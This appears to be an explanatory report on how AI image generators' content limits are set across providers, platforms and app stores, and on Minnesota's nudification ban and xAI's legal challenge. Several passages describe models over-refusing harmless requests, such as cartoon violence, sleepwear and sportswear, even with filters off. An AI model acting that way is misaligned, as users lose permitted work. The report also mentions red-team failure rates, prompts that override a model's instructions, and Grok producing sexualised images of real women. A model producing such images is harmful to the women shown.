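The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes mandatory age checks because they threaten anonymity and shut out adults who lack identification. The checks also put private data at risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that had used them to review age appeals. Persona's seven-day deletion rule would reduce the damage from such a breach, but an attacker could still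 take whatever the company held that week.

Altman argues for adult access on grounds of autonomy, and Kagan's dissent gives that argument some legal support. An adult who makes a lawful erotic picture of an invented person harms nobody, and may reasonably not want a record linking their passport to the request. Kagan accepted that states may keep such material from children, but she objected to letting a state burden adults more than it needs to.

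Strict age checks are most justified where passing one unlocks pornography, as on a dedicated adult generator or in Grok's spicy mode. Entering a false date of birth shouldn't be enough there, and a face-based estimate with a high cut-off, with a document check as a fallback, seems proportionate. OpenAI and Google have much less reason to demand documents from everyone, since an adult who proves their age still can't get explicit images. It makes more sense for them to apply teen limits when a user's age is in doubt and offer adults an optional check, as long as those limits still allow things like anatomy diagrams and paintings of battles.

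## Why does one model have different limits in an app, an API and a partner's product?

An image model usually reaches people through several products, and the company behind each product can add its own limits. For example, an app developer may rent the model from a cloud service, adjust some settings and sell the app through a store with further rules. The user gets a picture only if every company in that chain allows it.

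A company may set different limits on the same model in two of its own products. On 30 July 2026, Google announced that people could use its image model Nano Banana 2 in Google Earth to draw imaginary landscapes on real places. It withdrew the feature a day later because people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its policies, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026). Google plans to bring the feature back with stricter guardrails. Cloud customers had been able to build the same model into their own apps since May, when Tack (2026) announced its general release. Google explained that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth to show the world as it is. That is a good reason for a stricter rule, since a fake flood in a real town is more likely to fool someone in Google Earth than in an app for making pictures.

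### The settings in Google's cloud

Google rents its models to other companies through a cloud service formerly called Vertex AI and now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The older Imagen models on this service had simple settings for how strictly to filter content.

According to Google, one Imagen setting let developers choose whether pictures could show people of all ages, only adults (including celebrities), or no people or faces. A second setting controlled how strict the filters were. "Block most" stopped pictures rated low risk or higher, "block some" stopped those rated medium or high, and "block few" stopped only those rated high. "Block some" was the default, and none of the three levels turned the filters off.

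Imagen 4 allowed images of people of all ages by default, while most earlier versions allowed only adults. A developer who had never changed the setting could therefore start getting pictures of children after upgrading to Imagen 4.

Google scheduled every Imagen model for shutdown from 17 August 2026. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, tells developers to switch to Gemini image models and recommends Nano Banana 2 or Gemini 3 Pro Image, depending on which Imagen model they used. The Chinese edition, *從 Imagen 遷移至 Gemini Nano Banana 模型*, recommends the newer Nano Banana 2.1 instead of Nano Banana 2.

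With the Gemini models, a developer's control over whether images include people depends on which Google toolkit they use. Firebase doesn't support the setting, and the models draw people by default. Google's cloud API offers the same three choices, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* adds that the model determines whether to draw people if the developer doesn't choose. A separate setting in the cloud API allows images of celebrities unless the developer blocks them. A developer who wants no people in the images in a children's app built with Firebase would need to add their own check.

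The adjustable Gemini filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which is written for the text models, explains that each category has one score for how likely the content is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. A mild insult could score high on probability and low on severity. Developers using the API can set the filter to use both scores, but the settings in Google's web console use only the probability.

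| Control | Imagen | Gemini image models |
|---|---|---|
| People | All ages by default in Imagen 4, adults only in most earlier models | Drawn by default; adjustable in the cloud API but not in Firebase |
| Filter strictness | Three levels, with the middle one as default | The same three levels or off, with off as default, at least for text |
| Child sexual abuse material | Always forbidden | Always forbidden |

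Customers need Google's approval for some choices, such as the BLOCK_NONE setting, which stops the filter from blocking anything but still returns its scores so that customers can apply their own rules. They can switch the filter off without approval, but then they get no scores. Customers sometimes also need to be on an approved list to use pictures of children, and Google Cloud has an error code for those who aren't. A paying user reported getting this code when trying to turn a picture into a video, in a forum post titled *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*.

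No customer can switch off the filters for child sexual abuse material or sensitive personal information. Google also applies its own limits to other companies' models. When customers send images to Anthropic's Claude models through Google's platform, Google checks them for child sexual abuse material with its own classifier, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Anthropic's filters run as well.

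Because these levels are cut-offs, none of them can make an exception for medical nudity. To allow such exceptions, Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests having a second Gemini model judge each prompt or picture against the customer's written policy. This policy-conditioned guardrail increases the customer's computing use and slows the response.

### One harmless request under two settings

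Suppose a developer asks Imagen for an adult in sports clothes walking a dog. The table compares a strict configuration with a loose one.

| Where the request can fail | Adults only, "block most" | All ages, "block few" |
|---|---|---|
| Account permission | Google hasn't approved the account for pictures of people | Google hasn't approved the account for pictures of people or children |
| Prompt filter | A word looks even slightly risky | A word looks very risky |
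| Age check on the picture | The adult looks under 18 | No failure, since all ages are allowed |
| Sexual content check on the picture | Running shorts get a low score | Running shorts get a high score, which is unlikely |
| Celebrity check | The face looks like a famous person's | The face looks like a famous person's |

Loosening the settings helps with the age check and the filters but doesn't grant a missing permission. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a forum thread started by mkcoder, a developer used the adults-only setting and "block few". The model drew a dog in a sunny park but failed when the developer added a man in a jogging suit. According to the error message, only approved customers could generate people, so rewording the prompt would not have helped. Another developer in the thread had been on the approved list for weeks and then started getting the same error. These few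 complaints about a retired model don't show how common the problem was.

The thread also shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a block. Imagen refused mkcoder's request for a close-up of "John Smith" in a sharp suit, and a reply suggested that words like "determined" or "sharp suit" might be to blame. But Google Cloud lists the error code mkcoder received under celebrities detected in the prompt, so the filter more likely matched a very common name to a famous person.

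### Why the model can refuse with the filters off

The adjustable filters are separate programs that check what the model produces. Switching them off doesn't change the model, which was trained to decline some requests. The filters also send no feedback to the model, so it doesn't detect that a customer has turned them off.

Developers can often tell from the response whether the model refused or a filter blocked the image. When a Gemini image model refuses, it usually returns a sentence saying it can't make the image, and the software records a normal finish. When a filter blocks a finished image, the software returns a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY instead.

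TKR_Josh's forum post in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem* fits this explanation. With every filter off, TKR_Josh asked for a cartoon character firing a gun and got the reply "I'm just a language model and can't help with that." The same model seemed less strict in AI Studio, another Google product, even though AI Studio had no adjustable safety settings for images. TKR_Josh later found that the image safety settings had disappeared from Vertex AI too, so it is unclear how much control customers still have over the image filters.

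A developer can also give the model standing instructions, for example to avoid political subjects. These act on the model itself, so they can make it more cautious in ways that a filter level can't. But the model may not follow them, and a determined user may write prompts that override them. A separate filter is harder to bypass with prompts, which is why Google recommends using both.

### OpenAI's API and ChatGPT

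OpenAI's *Image generation* describes one strictness setting for API customers. The default, "auto", limits some material that may be unsuitable for younger users, while "low" is less restrictive. OpenAI filters all prompts and pictures under either option, and may require a customer to verify its organisation before using the models.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI sets the strictness instead of the user, partly from its estimate of the user's age. ChatGPT's language model can also refuse a request. Letting developers choose makes sense because a developer may know that all of its customers are adult professionals, whereas OpenAI usually can't see who is using the developer's app.

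In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the older GPT Image 2, a developer reported that the API rejected a request for two aerobics presenters in leotards as sexual, while ChatGPT drew them from the same text. One would have expected the API on "low" to allow at least as much as ChatGPT. The block came at the output stage, after the API had made the pictures. The developer had asked for six and received none, so chance variation in a single picture is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT may have reworded the prompt and produced something tamer, or its output filter may have been less strict. Another developer in the thread used only the API and hadn't had the problem.

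The API's error message includes the stage at which a request was blocked and a broad category, such as violence, but no score. OpenAI suggests that most apps keep this information for their own staff and show users a generic message. A partner's users may therefore not know whether the app, OpenAI or the wording of their request caused the block.

### Platforms and app stores add their own rules

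The platform Scenario lets customers use image models from several companies, and its *Content Policy & Copyright* describes what each model tends to allow.

| Model | What Scenario has observed |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | The most restrictive; strict on real people and graphic content |
| GPT Image (OpenAI) | Very strict on real people, more flexible on fictional characters |
| Seedream (ByteDance) | Moderate; blocks many Western characters but is more flexible with anime |
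| Flux 2 (Black Forest Labs) | Light filtering by default |
| Recraft | The most lenient on real people and copyrighted characters |

These ratings come from what Scenario has seen its customers experience, not from a controlled test, and providers can change their policies without notice.

Scenario adds its own checks. It rejects prompts for sexual content involving minors, and it checks images uploaded by users on its free plan for sexual content. When customers give reference pictures to ByteDance's Seedance video models, Scenario checks the pictures for famous faces. Large customers can also turn on a check for copyright and trademark risks.

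Scenario can review its own blocks and correct mistakes, but it can't lift a block by Google or find out exactly what Google objected to. This is a problem for a game studio that wants to draw its own characters. Google's classifier may recognise a character but have no information that the studio owns it, and Scenario can't supply that information.

Wrongful blocks also add up along the chain. If four layers each block 2 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests that fail is

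$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%.$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because filters tend to make mistakes on the same pictures. But developers can't reduce it below the error rate of the strictest layer they don't control.

A phone app also has to meet the app store's rules. Apple's review guidelines forbid overtly sexual or pornographic material. They also require apps that carry users' content to filter objectionable material and let people report it. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app, and it bans apps that claim to undress people. These rules cover the app the store distributes, so an image service may offer adults more on its website than in its iPhone app.

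### Who sets the limits on a downloadable model?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it. Whoever runs the model decides whether to filter prompts and pictures, and how strictly. Two websites can therefore offer the same model with very different limits. Leaving material out of the training data still limits what the model can produce, but other people can add much of that material back through further training.

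The developer can still set conditions in the licence. Black Forest Labs, a German company, publishes the weights of FLUX.2 [dev] under a non-commercial licence. It requires users either to filter out unlawful or infringing content or to review the output for such content before distributing it. The company supplies filters and may contact known operators at random to check that they filter or manually review output. Because the condition covers unlawful content, what an operator has to filter depends partly on local law.

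Such a licence may influence an identifiable business. It has much less effect on someone who runs the model at home, because Black Forest Labs can't see what that person makes. The company also released an earlier model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require a filter.

### Who answers for the result?

Google Cloud tells developers to test its filters and choose thresholds that suit their use. There is a good case for giving customers this responsibility, because they know things about their users that Google may not. A company that makes a horror game knows that its players expect blood, and a company that makes a spelling app knows that its users are seven years old.

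But customers can choose well only if they know what the settings do. Google Cloud's guide to the Gemini filters gives "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a list further down marks the medium level as the default. Google Cloud confirms elsewhere that the filters are off by default. A developer who read only the list could launch a homework app believing that a filter was protecting pupils when none was running. The developer should have tested the app, but Google would share the blame.

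It seems fair to hold customers responsible for a setting they deliberately loosened, as long as the provider described its effects accurately. The provider should answer for anything it promised to block at every setting, and for its defaults, since many small developers will never change them. A contract can divide the costs between the two companies, but it doesn't bind a woman whose photograph someone used to make a fake nude. Under EU law, a developer that sells an app under its own name can also count as a provider, so renting the model from Google doesn't necessarily leave all the legal duties with Google.

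The provider can also see requests from many apps, which no single customer can. If one app bans a user for trying to generate images of classmates undressed, the user can move to another app built on the same model. Neither developer would notice the pattern, but the provider might, though only if both developers send it an identifier that lets it recognise the same person.

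## Can the rules make room for art, satire, medicine and news?

Providers often include exceptions for art, medicine or news in their policies but rarely explain how a user can qualify. Minnesota's legislature banned a type of image tool with no exception for artistic or medical value. Grok's developer is challenging that ban in court under its old name, xAI.

### Exceptions in provider policies

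The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans, for example, content made "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations". OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions make a similar exception, allowing models to produce erotica or extreme gore only in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

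Neither passage lists evidence the user should supply. Google makes the decision itself, and OpenAI's models have to infer the context from the conversation.

xAI's own policy forbids "nudifying real persons". That wording depends on what the picture shows and not on why the user wants it, so it is easier to apply, but it gives a satirist no exception to claim.

A written exception also doesn't protect a post from removal if the filter can't apply it. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because several of its pictures showed nipples, although Instagram's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Instagram restored the post only after the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case.

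### What did Minnesota ban?

Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, signed HF 1606 on 7 May 2026. The House had passed it 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Three women had told legislators that a man they trusted had used AI to make fake pornographic images of them. One said he had done the same to more than 80 other women.

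The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as using a tool to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that person. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let users nudify images with it or nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service.

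The legislature borrowed its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list makes sense in a law about unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it covers far more than nudity. Most people at a swimming pool show their inner thighs, and the word "breast" applies to men too. The EU's list of intimate parts is much narrower.

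The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The statute penalises access to the tool, not views of the finished picture, so extra views do not appear to add to the penalty. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* instead says that the fine applies every time someone accesses a deepfake, so one viral image could be ruinous. The person shown can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

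If 10,000 people try to undress someone in a photo with an editor whose filter stops 98 percent of attempts, 200 succeed, and the maximum penalty is still $100 million. Under the text, neither good intentions nor an effective filter is a defence, although a court could set a lower penalty. The same company would not violate the EU ban if its safeguards were adequate.

HF 1606 exempts only services that require the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. The law defines this as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator. Because the exemption depends on what the service requires, a tool that anyone can use isn't exempt when a trained artist uses it, while an editor that takes hours of skilled work is exempt even when the user is making a fake nude of a neighbour. The rule therefore doesn't separate art from abuse, though it may reduce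 the number of fake nudes, since few people will spend hours making one.

### xAI's objections and Minnesota's answers

xAI argues that HF 1606 violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech according to its content and covers too much lawful expression. Most of Minnesota's answers are in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

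The state's broadest argument is that HF 1606 regulates a commercial product. Its lawyers say that the pictures are the users' speech and that xAI can't speak for those users, since it forbids them to nudify people and has sued some who did. They also cite a copyright case in which a court held that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not the same as reading the books. If a judge accepts this argument, the state has to meet only intermediate scrutiny, the standard the Supreme Court applied to the Texas age-check law. The lock-pick comparison fits an app that only nudifies people better than it fits a general image generator, because everything a general generator produces is a picture somebody asked for, and a court has to look at what the picture shows to know whether the company broke the law.

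xAI also objects that the law covers images without any nudity, such as shirtless men and people in swimwear. Minnesota partly concedes this. Its lawyers distinguish between a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo and a fully clothed person whom an AI tool puts into one, and they accept that the ban covers the altered picture. In their view, the harm is in exposing a part of the body that the person had chosen to cover in the original photograph. Many of the women whose pictures Grok altered last winter would agree, since a bikini picture was exactly what they complained about. But the same reading probably also catches a shop's virtual fitting room for swimsuits.

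One of xAI's examples of satire is a picture of Illinois governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota replies that the law already exempts parody, because no reasonable person takes parody for fact. This doesn't quite match the statute's wording. The test is whether people would believe that the body part is the governor's, and they might well believe that about a lifelike chest even if they know he has never wrestled. The state's lawyers also suggest that a satirist could make such a picture in Photoshop, but satirists wouldn't need that alternative if the law exempted satire. A court could still adopt the state's narrower reading, which would protect satirists without any change to the text.

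xAI complains more generally that the law has no exception for images with "political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical, or religious value", or for people who consent. Minnesota answers that people remain free to make such images by other means, and that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most adults, but a woman who has had a mastectomy can't photograph the breast that a surgeon might reconstruct. A program that showed her a realistic preview would probably break the law unless it required a surgeon's skill to operate.

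Minnesota defends strict liability by arguing that xAI clearly knows how to find abuse. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that the company detects a lot of abuse, perhaps often after the image has been made, but not that it could have prevented each case. Using the figures against xAI could also discourage companies from reporting abuse thoroughly. The state's stronger argument is that xAI admits it can switch the feature off.

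The state's best argument is about scale. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told legislators about a study estimating that a new image-editing tool on a social media site, evidently Grok on X, made 3 million realistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Laws against sharing such images apply only once the images exist, and RAINN says more than half of the victims don't know who made them. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reports that xAI would prefer the definitions in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and in Minnesota's existing deepfake law, along with an explicit exception for parody. Molly Kelley, one of the women who testified, told the station that those laws miss the problem because "the harm here is at creation".

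xAI has offered no estimate of how many lawful pictures the ban would stop. This matters because the company is attacking the law as a whole, before Minnesota has enforced it against anyone. To win that way, it has to show that the unconstitutional uses of the law are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. A few persuasive examples about governors may not be enough, even if xAI is right about every one of them.

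The missing exceptions are a good reason to rewrite HF 1606, but they don't do much to justify leaving nudification tools unregulated. A version that covered actual nudity, exempted verified consent and explicitly stated the parody exception would still prohibit nearly everything the three women described.

### What have the courts decided?

No court has yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and two days later asked for an emergency order to stop the law from taking effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. He wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that any harm was not immediate (Frank, 2026, *Order*).

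The company then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit. At that stage, a judge weighs the company's chance of winning, the threat of harm that money can't repair, the harm to the other side and the public interest. On 20 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI.

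Frank denied the injunction on 4 September. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He again counted the delay against xAI, but he called the constitutional questions complex and left them for Minnesota's motion to dismiss. xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to pause the law during the appeal, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026).

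On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit granted the pause that Frank had refused (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges presumably disagreed with Frank about at least one of the factors, but the order doesn't show whether they think the law violates the First Amendment. In its original motion, xAI asked for protection only for itself, so the pause may not cover other nudification apps.

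By then xAI had already changed Grok to comply with the law. It told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and now moderated over 10 percent more of their image-editing prompts, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). xAI's policy already forbids nudifying real people everywhere, so the most likely explanation for the increase is that the Minnesota version also blocks swimwear and bare chests, which the state's definition covers and xAI's own rule may not. The increase could therefore include many harmless edits, but xAI's figure doesn't separate them from abusive ones.

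### How do legal exemptions for art and news work?

Under the Miller test, a work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value isn't obscene, however offensive it is. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the test is whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work as a whole, so a local majority's dislike doesn't decide the case. Three years later, prosecutors in Cincinnati charged a museum and its director over an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of them sexually explicit. Museum experts testified to the pictures' artistic merit, and the jury acquitted both defendants.

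This exemption has never extended to abuse images of real children. In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a work's artistic value has no bearing on whether a child was harmed in its production. The same reasoning applies to a fake nude of a colleague, because artistic merit doesn't reduce the injury to the person shown. Artistic value is a better defence when the objection is that the picture will offend viewers.

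Germany's ban on Nazi symbols has an exception for art, science, research, teaching, civic education and reporting on current or historical events. The effect of such an exception depends on the people who apply it. For years, Germany's video game rating body refused to rate games that contained Nazi symbols, so publishers removed the symbols. In the 2017 German edition of *Wolfenstein II*, a game about fighting Nazis, the publisher even removed Hitler's moustache. In August 2018 the rating body began to consider the exception game by game, which allowed publishers to submit games with the symbols left in.

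Other exemptions are narrower. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows people to disclose an intimate image in good faith for medical, scientific or educational purposes, and the EU's "without right" defence can protect police and safety testers who handle abuse images. The EU's labelling rules for deepfakes are lighter for works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Whether a work qualifies depends partly on how it looks, so a private joke that looks like a news photograph would not qualify.

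In all these cases, someone can examine a finished work and how its maker used it. The jury in Cincinnati knew where the photographs had hung, and a German rating panel can play the whole game. An image generator has to accept or refuse a request before the picture exists, usually in seconds and with no information about where the image will appear.

Whether a news image is acceptable can depend on facts outside the picture. In 2016, Facebook removed the famous 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after a Norwegian newspaper protested. The photograph's history justified an exception to the rule on child nudity. A newly generated picture has no such history, and a realistic image of an invented war crime could mislead readers even on a news site. Newspapers therefore have a stronger claim to an exception for editing existing photographs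 than for generating new images.

### Why is a stated purpose such weak evidence?

A liar can write "for a medical lecture" in a prompt as easily as a lecturer can. How much a filter should learn from such a claim, or from any other evidence $e$, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(G \mid e)}{P(\bar G \mid e)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\bar G)} \times \frac{P(e \mid G)}{P(e \mid \bar G)}$$

Here $G$ means that the user's purpose is genuine and $\bar G$ that it isn't. The last fraction compares how often users with a genuine purpose and other users produce the evidence. If both groups produce it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the evidence doesn't help the filter tell them apart.

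In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of a naked torso, and 100 of them are medical students.

| Evidence | Medical students who have it, of 100 | Others who have it, of 900 | Share who are students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the prompt, before the trick is known | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Claim in the prompt, after the trick spreads | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Account opened through a medical school | 80 | 9 | 90% |

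At first the claim is quite informative, because few non-students think to make it. Once they learn that it works, students' share of those making it falls to 10 percent, the same as their share of all 1,000 users. A provider that tests its exception before launch may therefore get a much better result than it will a month later.

The medical school account is still useful because outsiders can't easily get one. But it shuts out 20 of the students, perhaps because their school has no contract with the provider. The problem is even bigger for art and satire, because anyone can be a satirist and no school or licensing body keeps a list. A provider that accepted only established newspapers and galleries would exclude most people who make political jokes.

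How much evidence a provider requires should depend on who would be harmed if the user's claim is false. If an adult lies to get an image of an invented person's naked torso, the result is a nude picture that is legal in many countries, so a provider that allows nudity can take adults at their word. If the request involves a photograph of a real woman, a false claim harms her, and the user's word shouldn't be enough.

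A provider can also hold users to their stated purpose after it generates an image. If a user claims to be illustrating a history lesson and then posts the swastikas to threaten a synagogue, the provider can close the account once someone reports the post. Closing the account helps little with a fake nude, because the victim has already suffered the harm.

### One picture under four kinds of rule

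The editor of a satirical newsletter might upload a photograph of a governor in a suit and ask for a lifelike picture of him as a sumo wrestler, explaining that it is for the newsletter. An office worker who wants to humiliate a colleague could upload the colleague's photograph and type exactly the same words, including the explanation about a newsletter.

| Rule | Governor, for the newsletter | Colleague, to humiliate him | What the provider has to find out |
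|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: allow satire | Allowed | Allowed if the filter believes the claim | What the user will do with the picture |
| Visible style: allow only obvious cartoons | Blocked unless redrawn as a cartoon | Blocked unless redrawn as a cartoon | Whether the picture looks real |
| Consent: allow if the person shown agrees | Blocked, most likely | Blocked | Who is shown and whether he agreed |
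| Audience: allow for verified publications | Allowed if the newsletter is verified | Blocked | Who runs the account |

The purpose rule gives the right answer in both cases only if the provider knows the user's intent, which it can't observe directly. The style rule is the easiest to enforce, since a classifier can judge the picture alone. It would restrict political cartoonists less than one might expect, because they have worked in obviously unreal styles for centuries, but it would also allow a cruel cartoon of the colleague.

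Requiring consent protects the colleague well, but it also lets the governor veto jokes about himself, which would end most political satire. The audience rule works for the newsletter as long as the picture stays there, but a reader can crop out the masthead and post the image as real. The rule also favours established publications over a teenager who is good at caricature.

HF 1606 treats both requests alike, and a lifelike image would probably violate it because a sumo belt leaves the chest and inner thighs bare. Whether the EU ban applies could depend on the camera angle, because its list of intimate parts includes bare buttocks but not a man's chest.

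A reasonable set of rules would require consent for any nude or sexual image of a real person, and for other embarrassing edits of private people. Providers could allow non-sexual ridicule of public figures in an obviously unreal style, and label anything that looks like a photograph. The weak point is identifying public figures. Filters that detect famous faces may recognise a president but not a town councillor, so the councillor's critics would face the stricter rule meant for images of private people.

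Another bill in the Minnesota Legislature, *SF 5310* (2026), would make it a crime to create, possess or share nudified images without consent. Because the ban depends on consent, it would restrict the mastectomy patient less than HF 1606 does.

The consent rule for sexual images should protect politicians too, even when the user claims to be joking. Cartoonists can mock a politician's voting record without sexual images. Nearly all the members of the European Parliament whom researchers linked to deepfake pornography were women, so a satire exception would mostly expose female politicians to abuse.

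## What do providers disclose about their limits, and can outsiders check them?

OpenAI publishes failure rates for its image filters, but they don't show whether a German teenager and an American adult get different results. Outsiders can partly check this by sending the same harmless requests from different accounts and comparing refusal rates. Regulators can also demand documents and data that the public never sees.

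### What do the companies publish?

Providers set out their rules in use policies and publish system cards or model cards that explain how they built and tested a model. Some also publish transparency reports. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists the company's cards and links to its reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety.

| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|
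| Does it define its categories? | The Images 2.5 card names nine, mostly without definitions | The use policy has short descriptions, with exceptions for art and education | The use policy lists them without definitions |
| Does it state differences by region or age? | Teen limits appear in other documents, not in the image card | Developer documentation gives regional limits on video | It bans whatever local law bans, without listing it |
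| Does it give error rates? | Yes, for forbidden images that get through | The image card describes internal tests and refers to another card | None in the use policy |
| Does it date changes? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a link to the previous version |
| Can users appeal? | Yes, if it closes their account | Yes, if it disables their account | The use policy mentions no appeal |

In its use policy, SpaceXSI (2026) forbids showing people "in a pornographic manner" but doesn't say what counts as pornographic. The company is more specific in xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*, whose examples include hidden-camera footage and pictures taken up someone's skirt. People can use the form described there to report an image that wasn't blocked, but it doesn't help a user whose harmless request Grok refused. Under SpaceXSI's consumer terms, disputes go to a court in one of two Texas counties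 unless the user's national law prevents this, and few people would sue over a blocked picture.

The date on a policy doesn't show what changed. SpaceXSI's current policy took effect on 14 August 2026, but its clause against undressing real people is older. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, first captured the clause on 12 July, according to its *Provision record*. The capture date doesn't show when the company wrote the clause.

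Developers also need to know when filters change. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that the model had started refusing ordinary fashion pictures, including sleepwear. The developer couldn't tell whether Google had changed its policy or the filter was making mistakes. A policy change would mean redesigning the product, while a mistake might only mean waiting for a fix.

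Google also spreads its information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for the model sold as Nano Banana 2, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the model it was built on, for acceptable uses. xAI, Grok's developer, says in *Trust & Safety* that it publishes a detailed card for each of its "frontier models", but it is unclear whether that term includes its image generator. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether xAI set a limit at the earliest possible point, by leaving sexual material out of that data.

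Scenario's ratings of how strict other companies' models are rest on its customers' experience, so they can't stand in for error rates.

### What do the published failure rates mean?

In automated tests, OpenAI deliberately tried to make Images 2.5 produce prohibited images. Such an image would have reached the user in 1.09 percent of cases with one of the release's two models and 1.41 percent with the other, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

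The results for single categories are even less certain. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary but doesn't publish them, though the percentages allow an estimate. For sexual images, the three failure rates were 0.52, 1.04 and 2.07 percent. The smallest number of prompts that fits all three is 193, with one, two and four failures. If that is the real number, the apparent fourfold improvement over Images 2.0 is a difference of three pictures. The extremism results fit 39 prompts. Both new models had a failure rate of zero, but with so few prompts the true rate for similar attacks could still be about 7 percent.

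OpenAI's card also has no over-refusal rate for Images 2.5, although OpenAI published one for its GPT-4o image generator in 2025. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether fewer forbidden images got through because the filters became more accurate or because they blocked more images of every kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two text models, has a section on users under 18, so the company could presumably report separate image results for teenagers too.

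*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), by outside researchers, reports much worse results for two other companies' models than OpenAI reported for its own. On T2ISafety, a public set of test prompts for image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52 percent of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 only 40 percent. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. The prompts were different from OpenAI's, and the researchers judged the images by the benchmark's definition of safety while OpenAI used its own policy, so the results don't show that Google's filters fail dozens of times as often as OpenAI's. A provider that deliberately allows bloody battle scenes would score badly on such a benchmark even if its filters worked perfectly.

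The same researchers found that Google's Nano Banana Pro often altered a prompt to produce a tamer picture, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to let a very unpleasant image through. An outsider who counts only refusals would miss many of Google's limits.

### How can an outsider test a stated rule?

One way to check a provider's limits is to collect the images people are already making. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. This is good evidence of a change on X, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from better filters, because X had also restricted image editing to paying users, and people may have been asking for different things. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and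 app would still produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, so a test on X alone would have been misleading.

A tester can isolate the rule by sending identical requests under different conditions. Suppose a provider says that adults everywhere may make non-sexual medical and artistic nudes. The tester could write a few hundred harmless requests close to the limit of what that rule allows, such as a diagram for a breast cancer leaflet or a marble statue in a museum. Testers in several countries would then send them from comparable accounts, through the app, the website and the API. The testers should be physically in those countries, because someone who only disguises a network address may still have an account or payment card from another country.

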